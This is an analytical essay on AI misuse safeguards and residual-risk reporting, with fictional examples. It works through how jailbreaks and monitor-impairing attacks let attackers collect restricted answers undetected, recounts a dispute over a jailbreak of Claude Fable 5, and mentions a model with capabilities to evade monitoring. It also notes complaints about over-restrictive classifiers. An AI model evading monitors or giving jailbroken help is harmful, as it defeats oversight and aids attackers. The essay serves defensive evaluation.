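OpenAI has published one test of whether it would notice such a person. Over two days, its system queued every active red teamer of ChatGPT agent for review, and staff banned them all. The company doesn't say how many testers were active. If the active testers were exactly the 16 with biosafety-relevant doctorates, catching all of them would still be compatible with missing up to 17 percent of similar people, at 95 percent confidence. A bigger limitation than the number of testers is that the published account doesn't indicate that they tried to look like ordinary users.

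The test also leaves out the time from a tester's first harmful message to the ban, which determines how many answers an attacker could collect. It doesn't show how many honest biologists the same process would ban, whether a banned person could return with a new account, or what happens to someone whose jailbreak already works and so triggers few blocks.

A more demanding trial would give testers ordinary accounts and several weeks to collect a fixed number of restricted answers without getting caught. Reviewers would see these accounts unlabeled among real ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in twenty such people would succeed, the developer would have to catch 59 out of 59 testers. It should also run honest biologists' accounts through the same process to count mistaken bans, and let banned testers try to come back.

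### Forty answers without a ban

Suppose an attacker needs 40 restricted answers, and each one carries an independent 5 percent chance of detection that leads to an immediate ban. The chance of getting all 40 unnoticed is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13.$$

Small differences in a monitor's recall have a large effect over a long task. If an attacker needs 40 restricted answers and the monitor has a 1 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of finishing undetected is $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$, so the monitor would stop only a third of attackers. A monitor that catches one restricted answer in twenty would stop most of them.

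Delays in human review weaken the effect. Suppose the attacker collects three answers a day, the task takes about two weeks, and a ban follows a week after the first flag. The attacker gets 21 more answers in that week, so only the first 18 have to avoid a flag. This raises the chance of finishing from 13 to 40 percent. The developer can reduce this risk by restricting the account while it awaits review. For example, OpenAI may hold back the model's output to flagged end users in the API until its monitor has cleared it.

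Bans help much less if the attacker can return and keep the answers already collected. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of being detected, someone who collects 40 answers gets flagged about twice on average, and so would lose about two accounts over the whole task. Whether that deters anyone depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

All these figures assume that detecting one answer is independent of detecting the others. A universal jailbreak can break this assumption. Detection after the fact depends largely on an offline monitor, which reads conversations after the user has received the answers. A jailbreak that prevents this monitor from recognising the first answer will probably do the same for the other 39. If it lowers the chance of detection to 0.1 percent per answer, the attacker finishes unnoticed 96 percent of the time.

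An average detection rate can hide this. Suppose half of all jailbreaks impair the offline monitor, so that it detects 0.1 percent of their answers, compared with 5 percent for the other half. The average rate of 2.55 percent per answer suggests that 36 percent of attackers escape. But 96 percent escape in the first group and 13 percent in the second, so the correct figure is about 54 percent. A developer should therefore run each known jailbreak through its offline monitor and report the detection rates separately.

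For biology, OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra separately from the real-time classifiers and the offline safeguards, but this doesn't show that the classifiers and the offline safeguards fail independently of each other. If both missed the content, signals that don't depend on reading the answers would still work, such as links to a banned account or failed attempts before a successful jailbreak.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

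Clymer and colleagues offer the most complete published method for combining these pieces. In their example, a hypothetical developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm in one specified way. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red teamers try to get the model to fulfill them. The developer tracks how many requests each red teamer has gotten fulfilled as the time they spend evading the safeguards increases.

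The developer measures the effect of bans separately, since constant bans would leave the testers little time to search for jailbreaks. During the main test, it tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, and the time this takes sets the penalty. OpenAI's two-day test lacked this measurement. Experts still have to adjust for illegal methods that the team can't try.

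The model treats safeguards as a cost in time. Let $p(t)$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds after $t$ days of work, and $f(t)$ the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. With $a$ attempts a year and damage $D$ per success, the yearly risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the release adds. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected one, apparently by mistake.) The red-team result enters through

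$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the number of useful requests a day and $E(r)$ is the extra time needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards. In words, a person with the safeguarded assistant eventually reaches the same chance of success as a person with an unprotected one, but takes $E(r)$ longer.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten people a year make a serious attempt. Each has a 10 percent chance of success after getting answers to 120 requests and no chance before that. Getting those answers from an unprotected assistant takes 40 days, and 30 percent of the people would persist that long, which gives $10 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ successes a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 5 percent would persist for 100 days, the figure falls to 0.05. If there would have been 0.02 successes a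 year without any assistant, releasing the safeguarded assistant adds 0.03.

If 10 percent of the people, rather than 5 percent, would persist for 100 days, the added risk rises from 0.03 to 0.08 successes a year, even though every red-team result is the same. No red team can measure how long a would-be attacker will persist, so that input, like most of the others, has to come from experts.

| Input | Where the number comes from |
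|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert guess |
| Time that attackers are willing to spend | Expert guess |
| Damage per success | Expert guess |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert guess |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
| Useful requests per day | Expert estimate based on capability tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team measurements, extrapolated and adjusted for bans |
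| Time the developer needs to respond | One month, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary |

The hypothetical developer also updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks, but this is an assumption of the example, not something a real company is reported to achieve. Clymer and colleagues call the example a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious versions of them. One assumption is that novices need at least two weeks of work to succeed. Threats that need only a few requests, or that unfold in a few days, remain an open problem for the method.

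Even so, the model can help a developer work out how quickly it must respond to a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate attempts that start at random times and assume that a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards on a chosen day. People partway through an attempt continue from where they are, but as fast as if the assistant had no safeguards. The risk rises quickly after the jailbreak appears, then settles at a higher level. With the example's inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable limit, so a developer that responds within one month would be in time.

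The month in this argument starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, not when the first attacker uses the jailbreak. With these inputs, the developer has about two months to notice. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep searching for jailbreaks after release, with the same access to social media and black markets as an attacker. If a jailbreak never appears there, the two months could pass without the developer knowing that an attacker had started using it.

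The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. This seems doubtful for a widely shared jailbreak, which could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. A developer should rerun the simulation with several times as many attempts after the jailbreak appears, and check whether the risk would still be acceptable if the jailbreak went unnoticed for two months.

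## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has three months before a universal jailbreak pushes the risk above an acceptable limit. The developer has to choose that limit as an input. Real developers also have to decide how much risk they will accept, and OpenAI's published answer is the phrase "sufficiently minimize" rather than a number.

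### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with High capability. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't set an acceptable probability of such harm. Two people could therefore agree that a release adds a 1 percent chance of severe harm each year and still disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

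Under the framework, staff choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard. Suggested measures include how much testers achieve with given resources and how long OpenAI takes to patch a known jailbreak. The framework doesn't include any of the thresholds, though OpenAI may have some internally.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient based on the model's capability, the threat model, the evidence on safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models, and then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Because the person who accepts the risk is also responsible for the business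 that gains from the release, the board's power to reverse a decision is the main internal check.

The wording of OpenAI's test leaves room to ignore undiscovered jailbreaks. Safeguards against misuse pass if they address "all plausible known vectors of enabling severe harm", and a jailbreak that nobody has found is arguably not a known vector. OpenAI could reply that a vector is a general route to harm, such as "a user jailbreaks the model", which would include methods nobody has found yet. This broader reading is much better, because the narrower one would let a developer leave out what may be the largest remaining risk.

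The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of models at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

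As a precaution in the meantime, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But a company that writes its standard while it has a model waiting has a strong reason to write one the model can meet.

OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting legal requirements. It is the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and it also covers a Californian law on frontier AI. Its threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. An attack that killed 100 people would count as severe harm only under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

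This second framework contains OpenAI's clearest rule for accepting risk. OpenAI won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. The decision considers the scale and probability of harm and includes "appropriate safety margins". Again, the acceptable level has no number. The published tiers describe what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so they can't be used to measure how much risk remains once safeguards are in place.

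OpenAI's only example of a safety margin is also about capability. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra in August. This is a sensible precaution because it brings in stronger safeguards earlier, but it doesn't determine how much stronger than necessary those safeguards should be. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 10 tonnes might design it for 20. Similarly, a developer could require that the risk stay acceptable even if some of its estimates are badly wrong. In the invented example of ten attackers a year, the added risk was 0.03 successes a year, or 0.08 if twice as many attackers persisted. If the limit were 0.05, the best estimate would pass, but a developer that also required the pessimistic estimate to pass would not release the model.

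OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This may be the most useful requirement in either document. A developer might write that its decision assumes outside experts need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If a team finds one in six hours, the developer has to reconsider the decision, even if it still feels confident.

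### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) relies on Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review and separate commitments about competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the reports include the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment. Anthropic can also use them to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

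This separates two questions that "sufficiently minimize" combines: whether the total risk from all companies' models is too high, and whether one release adds much to it. Companies can then report more honestly, because they can admit that the total is too high without pretending that they could fix it alone. But a company could also state in the same report that the total risk is unacceptable and that it is selling the model.

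If Anthropic's decision to proceed rests partly on a marginal risk assessment, which counts only the risk that the release adds given what other companies are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust is an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. An outside party must review the report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. GovAI describes "highly capable" as a very high bar. According to Anthropic, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewers since April 2026. These rules give people outside management a larger role than OpenAI's framework does, though most of the rules apply only in special cases.

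### A procedure for judging safeguards

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* offers a procedure that a developer can use with any company framework. The right-hand column of the table applies each step to a hypothetical cybersecurity model.

| Step | What UK AISI recommends | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Say what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they cover and what they assume | A novice with three months and $30,000 can't use the model to break into a hospital's network |
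| List the safeguards | Include those that block harmful help, those that keep attackers out, and those that keep the others working | Refusal training and monitors; identity checks; a team that repairs jailbreaks |
| Gather evidence | Use red teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, with third parties to collect or check the results | Three outside teams attack the complete system for 400 hours each |
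| Plan the reassessment | Test regularly after release, using new methods as they develop | Repeat the attacks every three months and after any universal jailbreak |
| Decide | Judge the evidence and the plan together, and share the reasoning with third parties | Release only if an outside reviewer agrees that the requirement holds and will keep holding |

The developer plans its reassessment before deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient. Evidence from before launch covers the safeguards and attacks of that time, but the risk the developer accepts lasts as long as the model is available. If two developers have the same test results but only one has a team ready to repeat the tests, that developer has a stronger case for release.

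The first step needs the most care. UK AISI gives the example of requiring safeguards to stop users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Read literally, this requirement would be broken if one expert succeeded once, and probably no capable model on the market could meet it. UK AISI suggests specifying the attackers and the assumptions, so that a developer can test the requirement. But the developer still chooses how demanding to make it, and could follow all five steps with a requirement so weak that almost any safeguards would pass.

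### Four arguments for accepting what remains

Developers usually defend a release by arguing that they will detect misuse before it causes harm, that jailbreaks are hard to find, that the same help is available elsewhere, or that the benefits outweigh the risk. The strength of each argument can vary with the threat.

The difficulty of finding a jailbreak matters most when each attacker has to find their own. Anthropic relied on this difficulty for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, aiming to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce". But once someone shares a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. A developer that relies on difficulty therefore also needs evidence that people who find jailbreaks won't share them or that it can block public jailbreaks quickly.

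OpenAI's claim about monitoring depends on monitors and staff stopping malicious users before they reach an "unacceptable scale of harm" and within "an acceptable time frame", but its framework defines neither phrase. This argument is much harder to make for the harms the framework covers than for fraud or harassment, where stopping someone after the tenth victim still protects many others. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting severe harm would be felt immediately or would be impossible to remedy, so detecting a user after the harm has begun is too late. The developer would therefore have to show that its staff usually act while users are still preparing.

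Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. It says the policy has real downsides with customers but lets it research and mitigate jailbreaks. Thirty days is probably long enough to investigate a fast cyberattack, but it would cover only part of a biological project that lasted for months.

According to the marginal-risk argument, withholding help changes little if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, while legitimate users lose something. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that experts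 on AI safety and security were split over the changes to the framework, including this one.

One objection is that the comparison gets weaker with every release. If ten successive releases each raise the existing risk by 10 percent, each developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but together they multiply the risk by $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$. Keeping safeguards slightly better than a rival's doesn't prevent this, because the other developers still compare themselves with the weakest one.

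Fixing the date of the comparison would prevent it. OpenAI already does this in its definition of High biological capability, which measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. But when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it considers the models that other companies have released since. So a model can count as dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 but as adding little to those available today. Developers should report both comparisons, since the first shows how far the total risk has risen and the second shows how much withholding one model would achieve.

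The benefit argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where the same skill can repair a flaw or exploit it. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argues that broad access has important safety benefits because its tests suggest the model is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at using them in real attacks. Defenders can then repair systems before attackers get comparable tools. OpenAI adds that this opportunity may narrow as offensive capabilities improve. Less than two months later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, so a developer can't simply reuse the argument for its next model.

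The benefits and harms also fall on different people. A software company may save a lot of money while a hospital that never used the model suffers an attack. A large benefit to defenders doesn't by itself justify giving everyone the same access, because a developer can often deliver most of that benefit through vetted accounts. The case for general access is strongest for the benefits that vetted accounts don't deliver, such as help for small organisations and volunteers who will never apply for special access. OpenAI's advisory group isn't required to consider benefits when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so if benefits influence a release, the company should say at what point in the decision it considered them.

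### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether one reported jailbreak made a model's remaining risk unacceptable. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak.

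On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension took a few hours to take effect, and Willison (2026), a software developer whose script checked his access every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

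Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

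Anthropic complied but objected that the technique was a narrow potential jailbreak and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models. It also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

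The factual part of this argument is well supported. UK AISI has reported vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and OpenAI also thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any current model. If the government's standard was "no jailbreaks", no frontier model could meet it. But it isn't clear that this was the standard, since the letter apparently didn't state one. The government may have thought this particular bypass was worse than Anthropic believed.

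The argument also doesn't show that the standard is too strict. If no model can meet it, the models may instead be too dangerous to release. For example, if every frontier model could help a novice start a pandemic after a simple jailbreak, halting all releases would be reasonable. The main support for Anthropic's position is its other claim, that this bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get.

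Anthropic tested that claim over the next two weeks while it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. This is good evidence that the help in Amazon's report was widely available, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Testing that would mean using the technique on problems that only Mythos can solve. Anthropic says the technique didn't expose any capabilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

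On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department to deploy the models with new safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which gives little idea of what technical condition the company had met.

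The main new safeguard was a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't tell how much the fix disrupts legitimate work. Users had complained that the model was too restrictive even before this change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

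The benefit is also hard to see. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. If Anthropic's tests are right, someone who repeated Amazon's experiment could still get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The classifier may be worthwhile if it also stops people from using the technique on harder problems, where Fable is better than Opus. In that case, the technique would be more dangerous than the comparison with other models suggested. Anthropic would need to publish results on harder problems to show whether this is so.

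Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". A statement from CAISI itself would carry more weight. Anthropic's early account was also incomplete. Its statement of 12 June said only that minor vulnerabilities had been identified, while its account of 30 June also mentioned code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic may not have known about the code at first, or may have thought it unimportant, but an outside judge would want to know about it immediately.

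### What to settle before the next report

The dispute lasted two weeks partly because nobody had agreed beforehand which findings would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak can significantly speed up even experts |
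| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The proposal doesn't yet settle how to combine the scores, and much depends on that choice. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. A trick that anyone can find and use, but that gives no real help, scores 0, 0, 3 and 3. A universal jailbreak that greatly helps experts, but takes rare skill to find and use, scores 3, 3, 0 and 0. Adding the scores gives 6 for both and multiplying them gives 0 for both, and neither result is sensible. Anthropic explains that the first two criteria describe what the attacker gains and the last two describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.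 It would work better to score these pairs separately, using the first to decide how strong the response should be and the second to decide how fast.

A standard for breadth must also account for how much the developer chooses to block. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. This catches more harmful requests, but it also means more bypasses lead only to harmless material. Anthropic thinks all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this minor kind. If regulators treated every bypass as a failure, a developer could improve its record by blocking less. They should count how many dangerous tasks a jailbreak unlocks, from a list that the developer and an outside body agree on before release.

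A developer that compares its model with others should also name those models in advance and say whether their safeguards are on, because an attacker who needs a second jailbreak to get the same help from another model has more work to do. The comparison should include tasks that the new model can do and the others can't. Otherwise, every model may score the same because the tasks were easy.

The hardest question is who should judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In June, the government acted without publishing criteria, and Anthropic assessed a complaint about its own product. The companies drafting the severity scale also develop or sell AI models, so they have the expertise but also an interest in a lenient result. Anthropic wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and has promised government testers earlier access to its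 most capable models and their safeguards. Under such a process, a body like CAISI could receive a report, reproduce the attack and publish a severity score within a fixed number of days.

The judge would also need more options than leaving the model alone or suspending it. Export controls were a poor fit here because they restrict users by nationality, and a jailbreak works equally well for anyone. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could legally have kept access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the directive, advises companies to consider whether they need controls for evaluating users' nationality. Such controls would make the next directive less disruptive but would do little about the jailbreak. A better set of options would let the judge order a developer to block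 one type of request, limit a capability to vetted users, or suspend the model if the first two measures would take too long.

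## Writing the remaining-risks section

For each remaining risk it lists, the developer should state what it knows, what it is assuming and what evidence would change its assessment. Published entries are usually too short for this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* card covers incremental leakage in two sentences, one describing the risk and one citing the novice test as the reason for rating it low. A reader who wants to know how many novices took part, or for how long, has to search the rest of the card.

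### The form of an entry

The form below has seven fields and works for any item on the earlier checklist.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Risk | One sentence on who does what, and with what result |
| Pathway | The part of the threat model that the risk affects |
| Evidence | Who tested which version, with what access, for how many hours, and what they found |
| Estimate or bound | A number with its unit, or a plain statement that there isn't one |
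| Main assumption | The assumption that would change the estimate most if it were false |
| Detection after release | What would reveal the risk, and what those methods would miss |
| Trigger | The finding that reopens the decision, and what the developer does first |

An estimate may rest on a dozen assumptions, and listing them all tends to obscure the most important one. The developer can find it by supposing that each assumption is false, one at a time, and seeing which changes the estimate most.

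The trigger for reassessing a risk has to be something staff could observe, such as any team finding a universal jailbreak in the released version. "If the risk becomes unacceptable" doesn't work, because staff would have to reassess the risk to know whether the trigger had been met.

### Two versions of the jailbreak entry

Suppose a developer called Alder is about to release a model called Larch, which could help a novice cause severe biological harm without safeguards. The names and figures are invented. The table compares a weak entry on unknown universal jailbreaks with a better one.

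| Field | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Unknown jailbreaks may exist. | Someone finds one method that gets past every safeguard and obtains restricted biological help on at least eight of ten test requests. |
| Pathway | Misuse of biology. | A novice who needs weeks of laboratory advice to produce a known pathogen. |
| Evidence | Leading experts red-teamed Larch extensively and found no universal jailbreak. Alder has fixed all reported jailbreaks. | Two outside teams attacked the release version for 600 hours and found none. They could see which layer blocked each message, and Alder did not ban them. A third team had found two in 150 hours on an earlier version. |
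| Estimate or bound | The risk is low. | If people with this skill and access found universal jailbreaks more often than once per 200 hours, the test would have found one at least 95 percent of the time. Alder expects that outsiders will eventually find one. |
| Main assumption | None given. | Attackers find jailbreaks no faster per hour than these testers. |
| Detection after release | Alder monitors Larch continuously. | A private bounty, further red teaming and a weekly search of stored conversations. All three could miss a jailbreak that fools the offline monitor and that its finder keeps secret. |
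| Trigger | Alder will improve its safeguards as needed. | Anyone finds a universal jailbreak in the released version. Alder then limits dual-use biology to vetted users within one day and reconsiders the release within five. |

The weak description of the risk is true of every AI model, so readers learn nothing about Larch from it. The better description defines a "universal" jailbreak as one that works on eight requests out of ten, so readers who think five would be dangerous enough can object.

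The better pathway names the attacker, so readers can see that Alder needs another entry for an expert who lacks only one answer.

In the evidence field, the jailbreaks found on the earlier version make the later result more informative. If the two versions were equally hard to break and the teams equally good, there would be only a 4 percent chance of both jailbreaks turning up in the first 150 of the 750 hours. That is decent evidence that the safeguards improved. The weak version of the write-up mentions only that Alder fixed the reported jailbreaks, so nobody could do this calculation from it.

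"The risk is low" could mean almost anything. The better version gives a bound that readers can check against the hours of testing, and Alder says plainly what it expects to happen. Readers can also see from the main assumption which attackers the bound doesn't cover.

Both entries on detection describe an activity, but the better one also states what that activity would miss. The last field commits Alder to a specific first step, which is easier to choose before release than just after someone posts a jailbreak online.

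Alder may worry that the better version makes Larch look more dangerous than a rival's model with a vaguer entry. Candour does have this disadvantage, and one company can't remove it alone. If regulators or large customers asked every developer for the same fields, a vague entry would start to look like missing evidence.

### Two versions of the leakage entry

For incremental leakage, Alder needs evidence about what people can assemble over time.

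| Field | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Users may combine harmless information. | Over several weeks, a novice collects permitted answers that together cover the critical steps of producing a known pathogen. |
| Pathway | Biology. | The novice pathway, without a jailbreak. Experts have a separate entry. |
| Evidence | A test of an earlier model found no significant uplift. | A university ran a six-week trial of the release version on a harmless task that needs similar skills. All 200 novices could use search engines and other companies' models, and half of them could also use Larch. Each worked for about 40 hours. Graders did not know who had used Larch. |
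| Estimate or bound | Low. | Novices with Larch got 45 percent of the critical steps right, against 41 percent without it. The 95 percent interval for the difference is −1 to +9 points. Alder had set a limit of 10 points beforehand. Three people with Larch and one without it got every step right, which is too few to compare. |
| Main assumption | None given. | Larch would help as much with the dangerous task as it did with the harmless one. |
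| Detection after release | Monitors catch 95 percent of harmful content. | A monthly check for accounts whose answers cover half of the critical steps. It can't link accounts under different names or see what other companies' models supplied. |
| Trigger | Alder will continue to study this area. | An automated test of split tasks rises by 10 points, or Alder changes how Larch handles dual-use requests. Alder then repeats the trial and applies stricter settings until it has the result. |

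The better version describes a person who works for weeks, and the trial matches that description. A reader who saw only "users may combine harmless information" couldn't tell whether an hour-long quiz was a fair test.

The pathway field keeps novices and experts apart. Without it, readers might take a result about 200 novices as reassurance about a trained microbiologist.

The weak version cites evidence from another model and omits the size of the study. The better version gives enough detail to show that the trial measured what Larch adds to the help already available.

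Alder's estimate narrowly passes its own test, since the top of the interval is 9 points and the limit is 10. Publishing the limit lets outsiders argue that it is too generous. Alder also reports how many people got every step right. The counts were three and one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Alder doesn't claim otherwise.

A biosecurity expert could examine the assumption about the harmless task. The weak detection line is worse than vague, because a monitor's recall doesn't measure incremental leakage. Alder can tell when the better trigger has occurred, whereas it could do nothing for years and still satisfy "continue to study."

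### Numbers, ranges and words

Ranges that look alike can come from very different sources. The interval of −1 to +9 points reflects only chance differences in who ended up in each group. Suppose Alder's staff also guess that between 5 and 50 people a year will seriously try to misuse Larch. That range reflects disagreement among colleagues, and the true number could easily fall outside it. Alder should say what each range covers and call only the first a 95 percent interval.

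A percentage also needs a unit and a reference group. "A 10 percent chance of a jailbreak" might refer to one attempt, one attacker or one year of release. Even familiar forecasts cause this confusion. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities in 2005 what a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow meant, many thought it meant rain for 30 percent of the time or over 30 percent of the area.

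The meanings of words for probability vary even more between readers. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent.

Readers especially tend to overestimate small risks. In a 2004 study by Peter Knapp and colleagues, patients who read that a medicine's side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18 percent on average, although regulators use the word for risks below 0.1 percent. Patients who saw the actual figure guessed about 2 percent, which was still far too high. A developer that calls a risk "rare" may therefore alarm some readers and falsely reassure others.

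Defining probability words in a glossary helps less than putting the numerical range beside them. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that readers of climate reports gave phrases such as "very likely" much less extreme meanings than intended, even with the definitions available. Readers came closer to the intended meanings when the range appeared next to the phrase. A developer can do the same by writing "unlikely (5 to 20 percent over the next year)" each time.

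In the 2025 card, OpenAI calls the risk from leakage "low", the risk from text visible before a block "limited", and the risk from trusted access "minimal". These words may rank the risks, but readers can't tell whether "limited" means more or less risk than "low".

Words alone are better than a number when there is no evidence to support the number. If nobody has tested whether banned users can return, "Alder has not tested this" is more informative than "5 percent". Words can also state the limits of a claim better than a percentage can. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found capabilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but that the institute did not directly test whether the model succeeds and makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

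### Sentences that claim too much

*"No universal jailbreak found."* OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak in Astra that met its severity criteria. It describes the testers' access and the criteria, but not how many people took part or how long they worked, so readers can't judge how thorough the testing was. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations for them. A list of remaining risks should report both findings together.

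Readers can interpret the hours only if they know what those hours include. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU hours for one part of its automated search on Astra, compared with more than 700,000 for GPT-5.6. But the Astra figure excludes the computation that the attacking models used, and OpenAI says its newer attackers also achieve more with the same computation. The two totals therefore don't show which model faced the harder test.

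The sentence "All reported jailbreaks have been fixed" describes the known faults but is often offered as evidence about the unknown ones. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of OpenAI's 2025 card, points out that red-teamers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, so it is now unclear how hard it is to find others. An honest sentence would also report testing after the fixes, such as "Alder fixed both jailbreaks, and a new team then searched for 300 hours without finding another."

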